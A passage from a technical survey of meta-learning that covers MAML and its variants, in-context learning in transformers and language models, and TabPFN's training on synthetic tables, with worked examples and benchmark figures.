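Omitting the second derivatives barely reduced accuracy on real images. Finn and colleagues measured 48.1% with FOMAML and 48.7% with MAML on a standard test, and FOMAML's network computation ran about 33% faster. They suggest that the second derivatives are mostly close to zero because networks of this type are nearly linear over short distances.

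Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed an even simpler method called Reptile. It takes several gradient steps on one task, reaches weights $\tilde\theta$, and moves the start part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\tilde\theta - \theta).$$

Reptile doesn't need separate validation examples. With a single inner step, it is the same as joint training, so in the example it would settle at 9. As the number of inner steps grows, its starting point moves towards 5, halfway between the two solutions.

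To see why such a simple rule could produce a fast learner, Nichol and colleagues approximated the updates of MAML, FOMAML and Reptile for small step sizes. They found the same two terms in each. The first lowers the average loss over all tasks, as joint training does. The second makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other. With two batches per task, the weight of the second term relative to the first is $2\alpha$ for MAML, $\alpha$ for FOMAML and $\alpha/2$ for Reptile.

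The same analysis suggests that ordinary gradient descent over successive batches already does some of what MAML does. Nichol and colleagues therefore expected joint training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong competitor to MAML.

### The first results

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on two image collections that became the standard few-shot benchmarks. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. MiniImageNet contains small photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, 64 of which are used for meta-training. In a typical test, the network is given one or five labelled examples from each of five new categories and must sort other images into those categories, so random guessing would be 20% accurate.

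On Omniglot, MAML reached 98.7% accuracy with one example per character. On MiniImageNet, it reached 48.7% with one example per class and 63.1% with five, compared with 28.9% and 49.8% for a fine-tuning baseline. The best earlier methods in the comparison scored 43.6% and 60.6%. These were leading results in 2017, but by 2020 several methods had passed 60% on MiniImageNet with one example.

The robot tests simulated a four-legged "ant" and a cheetah that moves in a plane. Each task was to run at a set speed or in a set direction, and the policy had 20 or 40 attempts for each gradient step. Starting from MAML's weights, it performed well after two or three steps, much sooner than when it started from ordinary pretrained weights or random ones. Pretraining was sometimes worse than a random start. A likely reason is that a single policy can't do well on tasks that reward opposite behaviour.

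A test with sine waves isolates this problem. Each task is a wave with its own height and timing, and the network must reproduce it from a few points. In the version by Nichol and colleagues, the waves average to zero at every input, so joint training can only teach the network to output zero. The networks that MAML and Reptile produce also output roughly zero at first, and what they have learned about sine waves shows only after further training. After 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, they closely match it, including the parts between and beyond those points.

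### Fast learning or good features?

MAML's success on images has two possible explanations. One is rapid learning, in which the starting weights allow large, useful changes throughout the network within a few steps. The other is feature reuse, in which the starting weights already contain features that suit the new tasks, so the inner loop only has to connect them to the right labels.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues trained networks with MAML and then froze some layers during the inner loop on new tasks. Freezing every layer except the last lowered accuracy on MiniImageNet from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per category, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The last layer has to change because the output that stands for "dog" in one task may stand for "airplane" in the next. Even without freezing, the features in the lower layers stayed almost the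 same through the inner loop.

Raghu and colleagues then removed the inner loop from the lower layers during meta-training as well, and named the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImageNet, did better than MAML on Omniglot, and matched or beat it on simulated control tasks. Training steps were 1.7 times faster than MAML's, and steps on a new task were 4.1 times faster. In these tests, feature reuse accounts for most of what MAML achieves. ANIL is still meta-learning, because its outer loop trains the features according to how well a last layer can learn from them, but the features are nearly all that carries over to a new task.

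If good features are enough, the inner loop may not need gradient descent. Metric-based methods, the main alternative to MAML for few-shot classification, adapt to new tasks without it. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, 2023) lists them as one of three families, alongside optimization-based methods such as MAML and "black-box" methods, in which a network turns a task's data directly into a learner. The best-known metric-based method is the prototypical network. It turns each image into a list of features, averages the lists of a category's labelled examples to get a prototype, and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest prototype. Meta-training adjusts the features so that this procedure classifies images correctly. The method is simple and fast, but Finn and colleagues note that methods based on comparing examples are hard to extend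 to problems such as reinforcement learning.

In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020), Tian, Wang and colleagues dropped meta-training. They merged all the training categories into one ordinary classification task, trained a network on it, and froze the network's features. For each new task, they fitted only a linear classifier to those features. The table gives accuracies on MiniImageNet.

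| Method | Network | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 4 layers, 32 filters each | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Prototypical networks | 4 layers, 64 filters each | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| Frozen features and linear classifier | ResNet-12 | 62.0% | 79.6% |

Filters are the pattern detectors in each layer. ResNet-12 is much larger than the other two networks, which may explain most of the apparent gap to MAML. MetaOptNet, a meta-learning method that fits a different kind of classifier in the last layer, is a fairer comparison because it uses the same network as the frozen features, and it does about as well as they do. After years of work, meta-learning had not clearly outperformed plain transfer learning on the field's most popular benchmark.

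### Does the answer depend on the tasks?

In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), Miranda, Wang and colleagues suspected that the benchmark explained the earlier result. They repeated the comparison with the same network and optimizer for both methods, and trained every model until it stopped improving. On MiniImageNet, MAML scored 62.4% after five inner steps, and frozen pretrained features with a fully fitted last layer scored 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error. But when the pretrained network had to adapt through MAML's five gradient steps, it reached only 25.1%. MAML had made the network much quicker to adapt by gradient descent, but this brought little benefit because fitting a last layer completely also takes little compute.

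Miranda and colleagues measure how varied a benchmark's tasks are by fitting the last layer of a fixed network to each task and recording how much each weight matters to the network's predictions. Each task then has a list of numbers, and the diversity coefficient is the average distance between two tasks' lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. MiniImageNet scored at most 0.117. If its tasks are so alike, one set of features can serve them all, and there are few differences for a method to adapt to.

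*Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison across 21 benchmarks, found that pretraining did better on average where diversity was low and MAML did better where it was high. Both differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and statisticians usually count anything up to 0.2 as small. The differences on individual datasets were sometimes much larger. Pretraining led by up to 1.3 standard deviations on a dataset of textures and MAML led by 1.0 on a dataset of birds, although the two datasets have almost the same diversity coefficient. Diversity is therefore a poor guide to which method will do better on a particular dataset. Because average performance is so close, the choice often depends on memory use and ease of training, and MAML needs more memory and is harder to train on large models.

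A learned starting point may offer more than feature reuse. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* mostly tested new tasks that resembled the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant that does the opposite of ANIL by freezing the last layer in the inner loop, which forces the features to change. BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks used a different kind of image. Feature reuse may therefore work well for familiar tasks but poorly for meta-generalization.

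Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, studied which weights the inner loop reaches. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". Networks that started from MAML's weights matched the target sequences perfectly after one update on 100 examples. Networks that started from random weights scored only 0.062 out of 1 after five updates.

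The adapted weights could also be combined by addition and subtraction. Tenenbaum and McCoy took the weights for the pair (1, 5), added those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). The resulting network produced the pair (1, 6), which it had never trained on. This worked much less reliably for networks with ordinary pretraining. MAML had evidently organized the changes that learning makes, although the experiment doesn't prove that this organization makes learning fast.

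### MAML in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent use of the idea is in language models that keep learning as they process text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes models with three billion weights that take a gradient step after every thousand or so tokens, which stores part of the input in their weights. As in MAML, the outer loop trains the starting weights for low loss after these updates.

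A small experiment in the same paper tests whether the outer loop helps. Tandon and colleagues removed attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier words, and relied on gradient steps for memory instead. The steps barely improved the predictions of a model with ordinarily trained weights, but a model whose weights had been trained to benefit from the steps predicted almost as well as one with full attention. The three-billion-weight models, which could look back only over a limited window, benefited from longer inputs as much as a model with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times faster on 128,000 tokens. Updating some types of layer in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable, so Tandon and colleagues let the inner loop change only one type. They also limited it to the last quarter of the network, to balance the amount of computation against how well the model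 uses longer inputs. *PERK* (2025) also uses gradient steps to take in long texts, but applies them to a small adapter added to the model.

Others have added MAML to the pretraining of small language models. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) alternated first-order MAML with ordinary next-word prediction in models with 11 million to 570 million weights. All of them reached a given loss sooner, and the two largest became two to three points better at recognizing names in text. *Meta-Pretraining for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Philippine Languages* (2025) found similar benefits for Tagalog and Cebuano, mainly for names of people, but they probably won't extend fully to names of several words.

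Most other recent uses are in fields where each new case comes with little data. Researchers have applied MAML to outlining the heart's wall in scans, predicting noise in pulsar signals and forecasting traffic after road closures. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) compared MAML with simpler pretraining for models that predict how neurons respond to electrical stimulation. With 1,000 calibration samples, MAML explained 39.7% of the variation in responses, compared with 34.5% for pretraining. MAML also explained more of the variation at every other sample size tested.

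Further training can still improve on a learned starting point. *Model-Agnostic Meta Learning for Differentiable MPC* (2026) trained a controller to follow a circle and a square, then tested it on a figure of eight. The controller followed the new path more accurately than an untrained one, but training on each path separately reduced the value of the cost function by more than 20%.

The inner loop doesn't have to use gradients either. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) gives a simulated agent a written instruction for each task, and a learned representation of that instruction adjusts the policy's weights in one step. The agent can therefore adapt before attempting the task. It matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with, and each round of training took much less time.

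## Language models that learn from their prompt

In-context learning is learning from examples in a network's input while its weights stay fixed. If a prompt lists "lune = moon" and "pain = bread" and ends with "mer =", a language model will usually continue with "sea". It produces this answer in a forward pass, which runs the input through the layers without computing a loss or gradient. What the model learns from the examples exists only in its activations, the numbers its layers compute from the input.

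Hochreiter's LSTM of 2001 learned this way, and so does DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learns new tasks by trial and error. Researchers designed the training tasks for both systems to produce this ability, whereas language models acquired it from ordinary next-word prediction.

### Why predicting text rewards learning

Many texts contain small tasks that repeat, such as a glossary, a column of dates in one format, or a story with an invented word in it. A model that works out the pattern from the first few cases predicts the later ones better. Suppose a passage consists of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each followed by its answer $y_1, y_2, \dots$. The part of the training loss that concerns the answers is then

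$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(f_\omega(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{j-1},y_{j-1},\,x_j),\ y_j\bigr),$$

where $f_\omega$ is the network with weights $\omega$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one prediction. Each answer first tests the model and then becomes an example for the predictions after it. The sum is smallest for a network that learns quickly from the earlier pairs, so gradient descent favours weights that make such learning possible.

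Pretraining is therefore the outer loop, and reading a passage acts as the inner loop. The meta-parameters $\omega$ are all the network's weights. Nobody chose the task distribution, which consists of whatever patterns occur in the text. People chose gradient descent as MAML's inner loop, whereas here the outer loop also has to find the inner learning procedure. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) deliberately train on a sum of this form in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. In language models, learning to learn is mixed in with everything else that helps to predict text.

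### GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described pretraining as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop, and measured how well the inner loop worked in GPT-3. They gave the model an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as its input could hold, typically 10 to 100. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

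| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscrambling all but a word's first and last letters | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3's score of 71.2% on trivia matched the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. Examples can add little to a model's knowledge of trivia, so they probably helped mostly by showing what an answer should look like. They seem to have helped more with learning to remove symbols, since GPT-3 could rarely do this from the instruction alone and such strings are unlikely to be common in its training text. However, GPT-3 could not learn to reverse a word even from a hundred examples.

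Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones. The full-size GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80.2% of the time when given examples. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. Examples hardly helped on some tasks, such as judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where GPT-3 did little better than chance.

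### How attention can take a gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), shows how the arithmetic of attention could implement a learning algorithm within a forward pass. For each position in the input, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one position with the key of another to score how well they match, then adds up the values, each multiplied by its score. Standard transformers first rescale the scores with a function called softmax so that they are positive and sum to one, but linear attention skips this step.

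Now take a learner with a single weight $w$ that predicts $y$ as $wx$. Its loss on the examples is $\tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)^2$, and the gradient of that loss is $\sum_i (wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$. At $w=0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i x_i y_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w = \eta\sum_i x_i y_i .$$

For a new input $x_q$, the learner then predicts

$$\hat y = w x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

A linear attention layer computes this same sum if each example's key is $x_i$ and its value is $y_i$, the query is the new input $x_q$, and the layer multiplies its output by $\eta$. The layer computes the prediction that the learner would make after its step directly from the examples, without storing $w$.

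With the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent gives $w = 0.2 \times (1\times 2 + 2\times 4) = 2$. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, which is correct because both examples lie on the line $y = 2x$. In the attention layer, the query 3 matches the keys 1 and 2 with scores of 3 and 6. The weighted values are $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $6 \times 4 = 24$, which sum to 30, and multiplying by 0.2 again gives 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so their step size would be 0.4 here.)

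More layers can take more steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer predicts only 3. It also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their labels, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The second layer takes a step on these errors and adds $0.1 \times (1\times1 + 2\times2) \times 3 = 1.5$, for a total of 4.5. A third layer brings the prediction to 5.25.

The step size is part of the layer's weights, so the outer loop learns it, and it works only for inputs like those in training. If the examples were $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, one step of size 0.2 would give $w = 4$ and a prediction of 12 instead of 6.

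The derivation proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems, each with ten examples. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. Its error also grew in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones they had derived. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single linear attention layer can do no better than this one step.

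Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They had learned a variant that also rescales the inputs at each step, which makes learning faster. The match with gradient descent was looser for standard softmax attention. Language presents inputs and answers as separate tokens, whereas the derivation needs them together. In a two-layer network, the first layer copied each answer next to its input and the second took the gradient step.

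Gradient descent is only one of the algorithms a transformer can learn. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that trained transformers switched between gradient descent, ridge regression and exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. Ridge regression fits a line to the examples while pulling its slope towards zero, much as the insect learner pulls its estimates towards a default length. Very large networks came close to the best possible predictions for their task distribution.

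### Which data produces the ability

Regression problems force a network to use the context, because every sequence contains a new function. But in text, most words keep their meaning from one document to the next, so a model can store that meaning in its weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examines which features of data push a network towards learning from context even when it could rely on its weights.

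They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters from Omniglot, followed by a ninth character to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could solve the task by memorizing the labels. In some sequences, which they call bursty, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could copy its label from the context instead. The test used two characters that the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could learn the labels only from the context.

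In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of characters grew from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer. Both conditions were necessary. In-context learning became stronger still when each character had several possible labels, with one of them fixed for each sequence. Text has all of these features. A rare name tends to occur several times in one article and then not for a long while, most words are rare, and many words have more than one meaning.

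As the network got better at learning from context, it usually got worse at recalling memorized labels. It could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with the second most common appearing about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The network then memorized the common characters and used the context for new ones. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same pattern of frequencies. Recurrent networks of the same size did not develop in-context learning from the same data, so the architecture matters too. The experiments used small networks and images, so their findings are plausible for language models but were not tested on them directly.

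### How many tasks it takes

A network that uses its context may only be identifying which of its training tasks the prompt comes from, without being able to learn a new one. Suppose it has trained on lines through the origin with slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt contains the points $(1, 5)$ and $(2, 10)$. These lie on a line with a slope of 5, so the correct output for an input of 3 is 15. A network that can only choose between its training tasks selects the slope of 3, which fits better than 1, and predicts 9. Ridge regression, at the noise level of the experiments described next, predicts about 14.3.

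Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how a transformer's behaviour changes with the number of training tasks. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, and each sequence held 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like a learner that chooses among the tasks it was trained on, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression.

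The effect of longer training changed direction between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, training longer on the same tasks drew the network closer to choosing among them, while above it, longer training made the network better at tasks it had never seen. The threshold is specific to the set-up. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered it, and larger networks raised it.

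Choosing among known tasks by how well each explains the examples is Bayesian inference. TabPFN, a learner trained on synthetic tables, does this over a much wider range of tasks. In the experiment, Bayesian inference over the known tasks would have given the lowest possible training loss. The network became a general learner because it fell slightly short of that solution.

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar change with images. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by applying a different random transformation to the pixels for each task and shuffling the labels. Trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them and gained nothing from examples in its input. Trained on more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, but failed on new tasks. With about 8,192 tasks or more, it could learn tasks it had not seen, but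 only if the network was large enough.

This learning procedure also worked, to a limited extent, on other kinds of images. After meta-training on digits alone, the transformer read 99 labelled pictures of clothing and classified the next one correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a network trained by gradient descent on the same 99 pictures and 48% for MAML. On small colour photographs of objects and animals, the transformer was correct only 19% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

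More meta-training can make a model lose its ability to generalize. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, observed that with a moderate number of tasks, transformers first learned to generalize and later went back to relying on the training tasks. They explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A general method is simpler to represent than a long list of tasks, so training finds it first. The list gives a lower training loss, and with enough training this advantage outweighs its complexity. With more tasks, the list is more complex and the general method lasts longer. A formula based on this trade-off, with three fitted constants, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

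In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy identified the circuits behind the two strategies. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probabilities of each symbol depend on the one before. Each source of sequences has its own probabilities. The circuit that generalizes is an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves what followed them. The circuit that memorizes condenses the whole sequence into a summary of which source it came from, then looks up that source's probabilities in the weights.

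Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of sources instead of one. Below the first, the memorizing circuit forms sooner and the network memorizes. Between the two, the network generalizes for a while and then memorizes. Above the second, there are too many sources for the network to store, so it keeps generalizing. They infer this second threshold from how the duration of the temporary generalization grows. An outer loop with too few tasks can therefore produce a learner that generalizes and then, if training continues, turn it into one that memorizes.

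### Do large language models run gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models comes from mechanisms similar to the one they had found, though they expected these mechanisms to explain only part of a complex process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that showing a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent does not show that pretraining on text produces such weights.

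Shen and colleagues' main evidence is that the order of the examples affects a language model more than it affects gradient descent. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. When they gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its outputs changed considerably. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one after another also depend on order, but much less.

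They then fine-tuned the same model on the examples it had seen in its prompt. Fine-tuning and in-context learning gave high probability to different words, and in-context learning was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight news items gave 42% accuracy. It took 512 items to reach 69%, which is comparable to the model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt. These results are hard to explain if reading the examples amounts to fine-tuning on them.

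A third argument, that the derivation's weights are almost all zero and LLaMA's are not, is weaker because the derivation fixes only certain products of weight matrices. Many matrices without zeros can have the same product.

The results make it very unlikely that language models learn from prompts by something equivalent to fine-tuning the whole network. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model hidden inside the network. Shen and colleagues tested two likely locations for such a model and found no match, but they could not test every possible location. What any such hidden model learns would also have to depend on the order of its examples.

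### Learning a task or recognizing it

If language models do not run gradient descent, they might not be learning in the usual sense. The examples in the prompt may just indicate which of the model's existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues raised this possibility for GPT-3 and expected the answer to vary by task. The model must have learned to translate during pretraining, but it may well have learned to unscramble words from the prompt.

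Tests with altered labels support the idea that language models recognize tasks they already know. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers scrambled which label went with which text, and language models still got a fair share of the answers right. The models must have used the examples to find out what the possible labels were, and relied on pretraining for the rest. Small transformers trained only to learn from context have no earlier knowledge of the task to fall back on. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), shuffling the labels reduced their accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is about chance.

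Yang and colleagues looked for both processes inside six language models with 3 to 34 billion weights. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each combining information in its own way. Some heads, used for recognition, pushed the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Others, used for learning, moved it within that set towards the correct label. The two groups overlapped little, and disabling one affected mainly its own part of the task. Induction heads, which many researchers regard as the core of in-context learning, belonged mostly to the recognition group. In these models, recognition and learning are therefore separate processes that work together on the same prompt.

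Other evidence for learning comes from numerical tasks. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3 a series of regression problems in one prompt. On a single problem, GPT-3 predicted about as well as a standard statistical method. It did better on the last problem than on the first, apparently because it had adapted to the kind of functions in the series, so it had become better at learning within one prompt. A model that only selected one of its existing skills would not easily improve in this way, although it could also be recognizing the family of problems more and more precisely.

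*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) considers tasks that never occurred in pretraining, which a model therefore cannot recognize as a whole. The model may still be able to complete them by combining steps it already knows. Because it can do this without learning any new step, success on an unfamiliar task does not show whether the model learned from the prompt or only recognized familiar steps.

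Harder tests require knowledge that the model cannot already have. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, puts new material into the prompt and sets tasks that depend on it. In February 2026, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Stronger models have come out since, but the scores show that models good at familiar kinds of tasks could still be poor at learning unfamiliar ones from a text.

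### What the context cannot hold

In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so each new conversation starts from the same network and the user has to supply the examples again. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore describes language models as functions without memory. The improvement that GPT-3 showed over a series of problems likewise does not carry over to the next prompt, and it does not change how the next model is trained.

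The context is also finite. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 20 tokens each for 100 examples. Shen and colleagues could fine-tune LLaMA on 512 examples but could not fit that many into its prompt. Later models accept much longer inputs, but even these hold far less than a training set. Kirsch and colleagues found that how capable a learned learning procedure is depends mainly on how much memory the network can use for its next prediction, and less on its number of weights.

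Reloading a saved prompt preserves the examples, but they take up space and computation every time. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that many methods for training on the input change the weights but discard those changes along with the context. To keep what it learns, a model has to write it into weights that last, as SEAL and Hope attempt to do.

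## TabPFN: a learning algorithm trained on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions about a table without being trained on it. A user gives it labelled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, along with unlabelled rows, and it predicts the missing labels in one forward pass. It learns in context, as a language model does from its prompt. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic tables, generated by a program they wrote.

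For decades, the standard method for tabular data was gradient-boosted trees, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Users have to fit new trees for every table, and they usually tune hyperparameters as well. TabPFN replaces this work with a procedure it learned in advance.

### From synthetic tables to a real one

"PFN" stands for prior-data fitted network, an approach that Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). In Bayesian statistics, a prior gives the probability of each possible explanation before any data arrive. Here the prior takes the form of a program that generates datasets. Training repeats five steps:

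1. Draw a data-generating process at random from the prior, for example a formula with random coefficients and some noise.
2. Use this process to generate a table with a label in every row.
3. Hide the labels of some rows.
4. Feed the table to the transformer, which outputs a probability for each possible value of each hidden label.
5. Change the weights by gradient descent so that the true labels become more probable, then discard the table.

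The developers freeze the network after it has trained on millions of tables. The user then gives it a real table, in which the rows to predict take the place of the rows with hidden labels. Reading the table is the inner loop, and the five steps are the outer loop. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes this as moving the computation for learning from the moment of use to a single pretraining phase.

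Müller and colleagues left out the position signals that transformers normally use for text, so the order of the labelled rows doesn't affect the predictions. To predict a hidden label, the network uses the labelled rows but not the other rows with hidden labels, so the prediction for one patient doesn't depend on which other patients the user asks about. For numerical labels such as prices, the network divides the range into intervals and outputs a probability for each.

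### Why the training loss leads to Bayesian predictions

Let $D$ be the labelled rows, $x$ the features of another row, $y$ its hidden label, and $\phi$ the process that generated the table. The best possible prediction under the prior is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\; p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi .$$

Each process $\phi$ makes its own prediction for $y$, and the integral averages these predictions, giving more weight to processes that are more probable in light of $D$. For most priors of practical interest, nobody can compute this integral exactly. A PFN with weights $\theta$ learns to output a distribution $q_\theta$ that approximates the result. Its training loss is

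$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tables from the prior. The loss is high when the network gives the true label a low probability.

To see how the two formulas are connected, take all the synthetic tables that share the same $D$ and the same $x$. Different processes produced them, so their hidden labels differ, and each value of $y$ occurs with exactly the frequency $p(y \mid x, D)$. Averaging the loss within each such group, and then over the groups, gives

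$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Bigl[\,H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and doesn't depend on $\theta$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Gradient descent can lower the loss only by reducing the KL term, which moves the network's output towards the posterior predictive distribution.

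A coin makes this concrete. Suppose the prior draws each coin's probability of heads, $\phi$, uniformly between 0 and 1, and the context contains four tosses with three heads. By Bayes' rule, the density of $\phi$ is now $20\,\phi^3(1-\phi)$, and the probability that the next toss is heads is

$$\int_0^1 \phi \cdot 20\,\phi^3(1-\phi)\, d\phi = 20\left(\tfrac15-\tfrac16\right) = \tfrac46 .$$

The network learns the same answer by minimizing its loss on synthetic coins. Of a million such coins, about 200,000 show three heads in their first four tosses, and about 133,000 of these land heads on the fifth. If the network outputs a probability $q$ of heads for this context, its average loss on these coins is $-\tfrac46\log q-\tfrac26\log(1-q)$. The minimum is 0.637, at $q=\tfrac46$. If the network output ¾, the share of heads in the context, the loss would be 0.654. The difference of 0.017 is the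 KL term, which training removes even though no one programs Bayes' rule into the network.

The argument guarantees a good approximation only if the network is flexible enough and training goes well. Müller and colleagues checked this with Gaussian processes, Bayesian models of functions whose predictions can be calculated exactly. The PFN's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones and got closer as the number of training datasets grew. The researchers then used a broader prior with no exact solution. The PFN came closer to the right distribution than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster than either. In experiments on a related statistical problem, *Universal priors* (2026) also found a pretrained transformer very close to the exact Bayesian solution for its training prior.

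Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on too few regression tasks only learn to choose among those tasks. A PFN avoids this problem because the program that generates its training data can supply a new task at every step. But low training loss doesn't show that the PFN will predict well on a table that the prior would almost never produce.

### A prior made of random causal models

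TabPFN's prior consists mainly of structural causal models, which are networks in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. According to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a competing set of models, the program draws a random graph of causes and effects, draws a random function for each variable, and computes the values row by row. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the label.

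For example, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be random numbers, and let $z_3=\sin(z_1)$ and $z_4=z_2z_3$, each with a little noise added. The program might use $z_2$ and $z_4$ as the columns, and whether $z_3$ is positive as the label. The table then omits $z_1$, the cause of the label, and neither column alone is much help in predicting the label. A good learner must learn from the labelled rows that the label is usually positive when the two columns have the same sign. The next table comes from a different graph with different functions.

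The prior gives the network its inductive bias, so a different prior produces a different learner. If most coins in training are nearly fair, with a density for $\phi$ proportional to $\phi^9(1-\phi)^9$, then three heads in four tosses lead to a prediction of 13/24, or 54%, instead of 67%. If every training coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, the ideal prediction never rises above 0.6, even after a thousand heads in a row, so no amount of data leads to the right prediction for a coin outside that range.

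In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prior matters for real tables. They kept the network, optimizer and amount of computation the same and changed only the synthetic tables. They argue that standard priors are too tidy. Their own prior mixes several kinds of function within one table and adds missing values, outliers and measurement noise. It also includes columns that predict the label well in the labelled rows but poorly, or even in reverse, in the others. Networks trained on these tables were more accurate on real data, especially irregular data. When the researchers removed parts of the prior, they found that the variety of functions, the realistic flaws and the misleading columns each helped separately.

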